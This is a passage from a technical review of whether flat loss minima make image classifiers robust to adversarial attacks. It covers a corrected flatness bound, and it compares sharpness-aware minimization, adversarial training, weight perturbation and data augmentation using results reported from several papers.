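Restoring the gradient term doesn't fully repair the published bound, because the bound's remainder lacks a factor for the size of the weights. Suppose all inputs have length 1, the two features equal the inputs, and the score difference between two classes is $100x_2$. The input $(0.87,\,0.5)$ has a score difference of 50, so its loss, gradient and curvature are all practically zero. Its mirror image $(0.87,\,-0.5)$ is 1 away and has a loss of 50, but the published bound allows the loss to rise by only $km/24=4/24\approx0.17$. Scaling the last layer exposes this error because it drives $B$ to zero without moving the class boundary.

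The published formula for the radius has an algebraic error as well. When the curvature term dominates, solving the bound for $\delta$ gives $(r/K)\sqrt{2\epsilon/B}$. The published formula has a cube root instead of a square root, and it also has a term that stays positive when the tolerance $\epsilon$ is zero.

### Shifting every row of the last layer

Opazo also objects to $B$ itself. Adding the same vector $v$ to every row of $W$ changes neither the exact relative flatness nor any predicted probability, since softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. But $B$ contains $\|W\|^2$, which grows without limit as $v$ gets longer.

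In the three-example network, the shift adds the same number to both weights.

| $w_0$ | $w_1$ | Probability of class 1 | $B$ | Published radius for $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.347$ | 0.347 | 2/3 | 0.107 | 0.042 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 2/3 | 0.214 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 10.693 | 2/3 | 95.3 | 0.0014 |

All three rows describe the same function, but the published radius varies thirtyfold across them. In every row it exceeds the true radius of about 0.0004.

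Subtracting the average row from every row removes the ambiguity and gives the lowest possible $B$. The first line of the example's table shows this centred version, whose $B$ equals the exact relative flatness. With more classes, the centred $B$ can still be far too high. In small transformers that Opazo trained on modular addition, it was more than 100 times the exact value.

Large shifts are rare in ordinary training. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets, the $B$ computed from the stored weights was 10% to 12% above the centred value early in training, and weight decay then reduced the difference. But some standard conventions for classifiers set one class's row to zero, and Opazo proves that this doubles $B$ on average over the choice of class. Two researchers could therefore report quite different flatness for the same classifier.

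### A bound that holds

Opazo replaces the published bound with one that keeps the gradient and doesn't depend on row shifts. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and let $D$ be the largest distance between any two rows of $W$. For every change $d$ of the features,

$$\text{rise in loss}\;\le\;\|g\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2 .$$

The last term comes from a bound on the curvature of the loss. Along a unit direction $u$, the curvature is the variance of $u\cdot w_j$, where class $j$ is drawn at random according to the predicted probabilities and $w_j$ is its row. These values span a range of at most $D$, so their variance is at most $D^2/4$. Because this limit holds at every point along the perturbation, the bound has no remainder term.

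Solving for the distance gives a safe radius in feature space for any tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\|g\|+\sqrt{\|g\|^2+D^2\epsilon/2}} .$$

In the three-example network this is 0.00043, almost exactly the true value. Dividing by the Lipschitz constant $K$ of the feature extractor gives a radius for the input.

Opazo tested both bounds on five ResNets and 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images, moving each image's features by a fraction $\Delta$ of their length in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The ratios in the table are medians over all 10,240 pairs of network and image.

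| $\Delta$ | Loss rose more than the curvature term | Gradient term divided by curvature term | New bound divided by actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The gradient term is important in trained networks. When the radius was calculated from curvature alone, the loss rose by more than the tolerance of 0.1 in 24% of cases. The new bound held in every test, but it was already 38 times too high for a 1% change in the features, because $D^2/4$ covers the most uncertain prediction possible and the networks' predictions are confident for most images.

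These tests changed the features directly, not the images. A guarantee for images also needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant $K$, and the usual bounds for deep networks are very loose. If the best available bound is $K=1{,}000$, the safe radius for the image is a thousand times smaller than the one for the features.

### The same measure as a training penalty

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, used $B$ to test whether flatness causes networks to generalize. They rewarded high $B$ during training, which pushes the network towards sharp solutions. Test accuracy then rose much later than usual, including in ResNets on CIFAR-10. They concluded that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalization.

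For this experiment, the row shift is a more serious problem. Write $B=\|W\|^2q$, where $q$ contains the features and the probabilities. The gradient of $B$ with respect to the last layer is

$$2qW+\|W\|^2\,\nabla_Wq .$$

A row shift changes $\|W\|^2$, which changes the weight of the second term and alters the predictions. Two copies of the same function can therefore receive different updates. Opazo proves that adjusting the penalty's strength can't generally correct this when there are three or more classes.

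Opazo tested the effect on 45 trained networks by copying each one and applying a row shift to the copy that multiplied $B$ by 100. After one training step with the penalty, every copy had diverged from its original. In each of the five ResNets trained end to end, at least one predicted probability differed by 0.99 or more. With the centred version of $B$, the copies of the image classifiers matched their originals to within rounding error. A factor of 100 is far larger than the shifts in ordinary training, so the experiment shows that the measure has a defect, but not that the defect distorted Han and colleagues' results.

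However, rewarding $B$ can create such shifts. Each step multiplies the average row by a factor slightly above 1, which raises $B$ without changing the function. In one set of five CIFAR-10 runs where Opazo limited only the centred value, the average row grew out of control within four epochs.

In longer CIFAR-10 runs, networks trained with the reward for high $B$ averaged 10.6 percentage points lower test accuracy than ordinary networks. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points after Opazo removed the reward and made the scheduled changes to the optimizer. The reward clearly lowered accuracy, but the results didn't consistently show the grokking-like delay that Han and colleagues describe. Three runs memorized the data but didn't have a large enough gap in test accuracy, and the other two had the gap but didn't memorize the data. Runs with the centred measure were just as inconclusive, so these experiments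 don't settle whether flatness is necessary for generalization.

### Which conclusions survive

Walter and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026. Their formula for $B$ is correct, and Opazo's objections don't affect the uncanny valley. The last layer's weights stay fixed during an attack, so a row shift multiplies $B$ by the same factor at every step, and $B$ still rises and falls. The conclusion that flatness doesn't give global robustness also stands, because it rests on adversarial examples that Walter and colleagues found in flat regions and on a formula that doesn't depend on the correct label.

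Flatness does not guarantee local robustness. Opazo's bound gives a local guarantee, but it relies on a small gradient, similar weight rows and a smooth feature extractor, and it does not include the flatness at the example. Adding the local curvature could tighten the bound, but only together with the gradient and a valid limit on how quickly the curvature can grow. This growth is easy to see in the scaled networks, where the loss is almost perfectly flat around an image but climbs steeply just beyond the class boundary.

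## Whether training for flatness makes networks less brittle

Training for flat minima could make networks harder to attack in practice, even though flatness alone doesn't guarantee robustness. The best-known method is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Researchers have tested it on its own and inside *adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it.

### Changing the weights and changing the inputs

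SAM looks for weights $W$ at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change $u$:

$$\min_W\;\max_{\|u\|\le\rho}\;L(W+u).$$

Finding the worst change exactly would take too long, so SAM estimates it with one uphill step. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at $W$ and move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $W+\rho\,\nabla L/\|\nabla L\|$.
2. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
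3. Return to $W$ and take an ordinary downhill step there, using the second gradient.

For small $\rho$, the second gradient is approximately $\nabla L+\rho H\nabla L/\|\nabla L\|$, which is the gradient of $L+\rho\|\nabla L\|$. SAM therefore penalizes steep slopes along the training path, but it doesn't directly penalize the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the final weights.

A model with two weights shows how SAM can lead to a flatter minimum. Let the output be $w_1w_2$, the label 1 and the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The Hessian has a trace of 9.1 at the exact fit $(3,\tfrac13)$ and 2 at the exact fit $(1,1)$. Suppose training jumps back and forth across the valley near the sharper fit, with $w_1=3$ and outputs of 0.9 and 1.1. An ordinary gradient step of size $\eta$ raises $w_1$ by $0.030\eta$ on one side and lowers it by $0.037\eta$ on the other. SAM with radius $\rho=0.1$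 raises it by $0.080\eta$ and lowers it by $0.188\eta$, so its net movement towards the flatter fits is about sixteen times as fast as ordinary gradient descent's.

Adversarial training has a similar objective, but the worst-case change applies to the inputs:

$$\min_W\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell(W;\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that a network that tolerates small changes to its weights should also tolerate small changes to its input, and vice versa, because a layer multiplies its weights by its input. Ma and Ying's inequality holds for the same reason.

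An attacker can choose a separate $\delta_i$ for each image, but SAM normally uses one weight change for a whole batch. Zhang and colleagues write SAM's objective with the maximum inside the average, as if each example had its own weight change, which makes SAM look more like adversarial training than it is.

### SAM under attack

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and tested it with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The attacks could change each image by a total distance of at most 32/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

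| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.5$ | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial training, distance 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training, distance 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the rise from 3.4% to 25.4%, but this is measured against Adam, an unusually weak baseline here. Compared with SGD, SAM with $\rho=0.4$ slightly more than doubles the accuracy under attack and adds about two points on unaltered images. An earlier workshop paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), used SGD as its baseline and found that SAM raised accuracy from 21.2% to 36.2% at the same attack distance.

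The comparison with adversarial training also depends on the chosen setting. Strong adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by over 12 points relative to SGD. The mild version lowers it by about two points and is still more than twice as accurate under attack as SAM with $\rho=0.4$. SAM, however, doesn't lower ordinary accuracy and takes less computation than the adversarial training runs, which took about ten times as much as standard training.

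These attacks are very weak. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, a distance of 32/255 changes each one by about 0.6 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The more common limit of 8/255 per number allows a total distance about 14 times as long. Wei and colleagues found that SAM's protection shrinks quickly as the limit grows. Their network trained with SAM at $\rho=0.4$ classified 28.3% of the images correctly when each number could change by up to 1/255, but only 6.5% when the limit was 2/255. For a network adversarially trained with the 1/255 limit, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 46.6%.

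The gain also varied with the architecture. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 43.6% in the 18-layer network, but only from 39.6% to 42.0% in a wide residual network and from 21.3% to 24.2% in a vision transformer. In a text classifier trained on film reviews, SAM lowered the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%.

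### Robust and non-robust features

To explain the improvement, Zhang and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with two kinds of features. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The *robust feature* $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, so a small change can't flip its sign. The $n$ *non-robust features* are normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. (Here $\eta$ is a property of the data, not a step size.)

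Each non-robust feature carries little information, but together they can be useful. With $n=100$ and $\eta=0.1$, the sign of their sum matches the label 84% of the time. An attacker who moves each of them by 0.05 in the wrong direction reduces this to 69%. A classifier is therefore more robust if it relies more on $x_1$, which Zhang and colleagues measure with the ratio

$$R=\frac{w_1}{w_2+\dots+w_{n+1}}.$$

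They derive this ratio for all three training methods:

$$R_{\text{standard}}=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n\eta},\qquad R_{\text{adversarial}}=\frac{\eta}{\eta-\epsilon}\,R_{\text{standard}},\qquad R_{\text{SAM}}\approx\left(1+\tfrac23\rho^2\right)R_{\text{standard}} .$$

Both adversarial training and SAM increase the weight on the robust feature, but by very different amounts. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, adversarial training doubles the ratio. SAM with $\rho=0.1$ raises it by 0.7%. According to the formula, SAM would need $\rho\approx1.22$ to double the ratio, but Zhang and colleagues derived the formula for small $\rho$.

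The model leaves out most of what makes the question difficult for neural networks. It has no hidden layers, so one can't rescale a layer against the next. It also has no finite training set to fit exactly. The loss is the error rate over the whole distribution and determines a single best ratio of weights. SAM changes that ratio, whereas in a large network it is supposed to find a flatter solution among many exact fits. The model therefore shows how weight changes could favour robust features, but not that a flatter minimum is responsible. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't directly extend to networks with several layers, though they expect the insight to carry over.

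### Flatness within adversarial training

Adversarial training has its own form of overfitting, called *robust overfitting*. After a certain point, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on the training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Early stopping, which uses the weights saved before the decline, is a simple remedy.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduces another remedy, *adversarial weight perturbation* (AWP), which combines SAM's idea with adversarial training. AWP minimizes the loss after harmful changes to both the inputs and the weights. The goal is a flat minimum of the *robust loss*, the loss on attacked inputs, rather than of the ordinary training loss.

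Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested whether flatter networks are more robust. They used many variants of adversarial training to train 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. To measure sharpness, they randomly changed each layer's weights by up to half the length of its weight vector, attacked the images again and recorded the average rise in robust loss. Because these changes scale with the weights, rescaling the layers doesn't affect the measure.

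Across all the networks, the measure correlated at 0.85 with the robust loss on test images. A worst-case version, which uses the most harmful weight change of up to 0.075% of the norm of each layer's weights, correlated at only 0.54. The largest Hessian eigenvalue didn't correlate with robustness. It was 1,990 in the standard network, but scaling the weights changed it to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

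For some of these networks, the table shows the sharpness at the end of training and the share of images that the attacks made the network misclassify.

| Variant of adversarial training | Training images | Test images, end of training | Test images, early stopping | Average-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.7% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 1.21 |
| With AWP | 43.1% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 0.35 |
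| With extra unlabelled images | 43.2% | 48.9% | 48.9% | 0.32 |
| With Entropy-SGD, which seeks wide valleys | 46.1% | 58.6% | 56.9% | 0.28 |
| With averaged weights | 10.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% | 1.28 |
| With the Mish activation function | 5.3% | 59.8% | 53.7% | 1.56 |

AWP lowers the test error by 8.5 points at the end of training but by one point with early stopping, so most of its benefit comes from preventing robust overfitting. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reaches the same conclusion after varying the size of the weight changes. Small changes somewhat improved the best robustness reached during training, but large ones reduced it considerably. If resisting weight changes automatically helped a network resist input changes, larger weight changes shouldn't do this much damage. The paper's explanation is that the network uses up capacity defending against the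 weight changes.

The network trained with Entropy-SGD is the flattest in the table but not the most robust. Its test error is almost ten points higher than that of the network trained with extra images. The networks with averaged weights and with Mish are slightly sharper and slightly more robust than the standard one.

The three flattest networks also fit their attacked training images much less closely than the standard network does, so the correlation could reflect how well each network memorized those images. Stutz and colleagues found that early stopping also leads to flatter points, which is consistent with both this explanation and the idea that flatness itself causes robustness. They also warn against expecting flatness of the ordinary loss to correlate with robustness. Their result is about a loss that already includes the attacks, so it provides little evidence about a network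 trained only on unaltered images.

### Many learners, mild and strong attacks

A similar question comes up when several computers train a network together. In *centralized* training, they update one shared network. In *decentralized* training, each computer keeps its own copy of the network and its own share of the data, and repeatedly averages its copy's weights with those of its neighbours. The copies differ slightly, which can push them out of sharp minima.

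Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025) prove in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* that decentralized training moves away from a local minimum faster than centralized training. With step size $\mu$ and batch size $B$ per computer, the expected rise in robust loss after a limited number of steps contains a term proportional to $\mu/B$ in both methods. Decentralized training adds a term proportional to $\mu^2$, which comes from differences between the computers' copies of the model. This second term matters only with large batches, because otherwise the first term dominates.

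The theorem also requires very small attacks, at most of order $\mu^2$. Ignoring constants, a step size of $\mu = 0.01$ gives a limit of 0.0001, which is over a hundred times smaller than the smallest per-number limit in the experiments, 3/255.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, using 16 computers in their main experiments. They judged flatness from plots of the robust loss along random directions in weight space. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 3/255, or the whole image by a total distance of at most 128/255, the decentralized networks were flatter than the centralized ones and more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images. When the limit was 8/255 per pixel value, the decentralized networks were not reliably flatter, and some were sharper, but they were still more robust.

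In the experiments with strong attacks, centralized training also had a noticeably higher training error. Cao and colleagues suggest that decentralized training did better there because it minimized the robust loss better. Flatness may have contributed under mild attacks, but it can't explain why the advantage remains when the more robust network is the sharper one.

### Flatter minima from altered images

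Data augmentation is similar to adversarial training but milder, since it trains a network on altered inputs without choosing the worst ones. Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* that augmentation flattens minima if it produces enough images close to the originals.

Their argument starts from inputs and leads to weights. Suppose the loss is zero for every input within a distance $\gamma$ of a training example. A small weight change has the same effect on the output as some small input change, so the loss must also be zero for small enough weight changes. For a network with one output, the safe distance in weight space is approximately

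$$\gamma\cdot\min_i\frac{\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|}{\|\nabla_Wf(x_i)\|}.$$

This formula gives the weakest guarantee for the least sensitive networks. If the input gradient is zero at one training example, the safe distance is zero. The argument also derives flatness from robustness, so it can't establish that flatness causes robustness.

Yoo and Yoon's theorem about the resulting minima is also limited. It shows that the sharpest minimum that fits the augmented data is at least as flat as the sharpest one that fits the original data, but training might not reach either of them.

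They trained wide residual networks with five augmentation methods. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix produce some images close to the originals, but DeepAugment and StyleAug produce almost none on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with sharpness measured by Keskar and colleagues' method and robustness as error rates.

| Augmentation | Sharpness | Corrupted images | Attacks limited by total distance | Attacks limited per number |
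|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.28 | 30.5% | 77.7% | 98.5% |
| AugMix | 7.42 | 15.2% | 70.7% | 99.6% |
| RandAugment | 7.32 | 19.7% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| PixMix | 9.19 | 10.6% | 65.2% | 99.5% |
| DeepAugment | 11.13 | 31.9% | 91.1% | 100% |
| StyleAug | 19.84 | 30.5% | 91.1% | 100% |

The three methods that flatten the minimum greatly reduce the error on corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones. They help less against attacks that limit the total distance an input can move, and not at all against attacks that limit the change to each input value. Among the three, PixMix has the highest sharpness but the lowest error on corrupted images, so the ranking by flatness doesn't match the ranking by error. On the reduced ImageNet, the three methods again find flatter minima, but they raise the error under the attack limited by total distance by 1.0 to 5.7 points.

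Yoo and Yoon interpret their results as strong support for the link between flatness and robustness. The results support it well for common corruptions on CIFAR, but not for attacks.

### Sharper minima after regularization

Mason-Williams and colleagues found sharper minima after weight decay, augmentation and SAM in a comparison that covered residual networks, VGG networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet. For each network and dataset, they compared a baseline against weight decay, data augmentation, SAM, SAM plus weight decay, and SAM plus data augmentation. They ran each setting ten times, starting every method from the same ten sets of weights and presenting the data in the same order.

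The table gives results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy. Both sharpness measures correct for rescaling, and higher values mean a sharper minimum.

| Training | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 0.032 | 35 |
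| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.096 | 67.1% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The baseline had the flattest minimum and the worst calibration. SAM's minimum was more than twice as sharp by both measures, but its accuracy was over seven points higher on both ordinary and corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, SAM almost quadrupled relative flatness (higher values mean a sharper minimum) and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 38.8% to 41.9%.

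There were exceptions. Weight decay alone made the CIFAR-10 network sharper without significantly improving its accuracy. On the reduced ImageNet, SAM alone lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427, and its small gain on corrupted images wasn't statistically significant.

The very large increases with augmentation need some caution because the augmented networks do not quite fit their training data exactly. Adding the reported gap between training and test accuracy to the test accuracy gives a training accuracy of 100% for the baseline, but about 99% with augmentation and 98% with augmentation and SAM. The augmented networks also have lower calibration errors, which suggests they are less overconfident, and lower confidence may explain part of the hundredfold increase.

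SAM's radius shows the same problem more clearly. In a separate series, Mason-Williams and colleagues changed only $\rho$:

| $\rho$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 72.0% | 58.6% | 35 |
| 0.0025 | 100% | 73.3% | 60.1% | 22 |
| 0.005 | 100% | 74.2% | 61.0% | 58 |
| 0.025 | 100% | 77.4% | 64.2% | 70 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 79.4% | 66.3% | 75 |
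| 0.25 | 93% | 83.5% | 68.5% | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 62.9% | 52.8% | 4,156 |

In the last two rows, the network no longer fits its training data, and the sharpness measure jumps. The rows from 0 to 0.05 are a fairer comparison because training accuracy stays at 100%. SAM flattens the minimum only at the smallest radius. At larger radii, the minimum is sharper than the baseline's, yet accuracy on corrupted images continues to improve. If SAM worked mainly by lowering this kind of sharpness, the improvement should have stopped or reversed.

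Mason-Williams and colleagues tested their idea that sharper networks have learned more complex functions by training small networks to separate an inner circle of points from an outer one, then moving the circles closer together. All the networks classified the training and test points perfectly, but the minima got sharper as the gap narrowed. The networks also became easier to attack in one sense, because a boundary in a narrower gap must be closer to some of the points. Sharpness and brittleness increased together here because narrowing the gap increased both.

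In another, less convincing test, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasingly random labels but measured sharpness using the correct ones. With all labels random, the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 to 283, while relative flatness rose only from 34 to 47. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on the error on each example, and these networks had learned wrong answers for most of them. Relative flatness doesn't use the labels in this setting, so its increase of about 40% is probably the better estimate of the change in sharpness.

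None of these experiments includes an adversarial attack. Networks can resist noise and blur but fail against changes chosen to fool them, as Yoo and Yoon's results show. In other settings, SAM may not improve robustness to corruptions either. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per type of corruption and found slightly lower accuracy with SAM (32.6%) than with SGD (34.9%).

The study also raises doubts about judging flatness from plots of the loss. In plots along two directions, the minimum often looked wider after regularization even when the sharpness measures had gone up. Cao and colleagues relied on similar plots, though theirs averaged over several random directions.

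### Interfering with flatness during training

Han and colleagues delayed generalization in grokking experiments by rewarding sharpness, which is closer to a causal test than any comparison of finished networks. But besides changing flatness, the reward can keep the network uncertain or enlarge its features, and either effect alone could delay learning. The reward also depends on the row shifts that Opazo objected to. Fan and colleagues' grokking results conflict with Han and colleagues' because basin volume shrank while test accuracy rose.

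Even if flatness were necessary for accuracy on new data, a flat and accurate network could still be vulnerable to attack. To test directly whether flatness explains SAM's robustness, researchers could train networks with SAM's procedure while preventing sharpness from falling, then attack them. If these networks were still more robust than networks trained with SGD, flatness couldn't be the reason.

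### How SAM could improve robustness without flatness

SAM could make a function less steep while making its minimum sharper. In a two-class classifier, the main part of the curvature at one example is $q(1-q)\|\nabla_Wf\|^2$, where $q$ is the probability of the correct class and $f$ is the score in favour of that class. Suppose ordinary training gives a score of 9.2, so that $q$ is 0.9999, and SAM gives 4.6, so that $q$ is 0.99. If SAM also reduces the length of both the weight gradient and the input gradient from 10 to 2, the score becomes a fifth as sensitive to small input changes, but this part of the curvature rises from about 0.01 to 0.04.

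The curvature rises from about 0.01 to 0.04 because the network is less confident, which makes the minimum about four times as sharp. The function is still harder to attack than before. If it is roughly linear near the example, an attacker must now move the input by 2.3 instead of 0.92 to change the class.

These numbers are only an illustration, but the mechanism follows from SAM's objective. SAM penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and in the first layer this gradient shares a factor with the input gradient. Training can reduce that factor without ending at a flat minimum. Zhang and colleagues' idea that SAM favours robust features is compatible with this, since a network that relies less on fragile features should have smaller input gradients.

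SAM seems to improve robustness to weak attacks, but the evidence that flatness is the cause is poor. Zhang and colleagues attacked networks trained with SAM, and Mason-Williams and colleagues measured the sharpness of such networks, but they used different training settings, so one can't match robustness to sharpness network by network. SAM also increased sharpness for most values of $\rho$, so it more likely improves robustness by changing the function itself, through smaller input gradients or a different choice of features.
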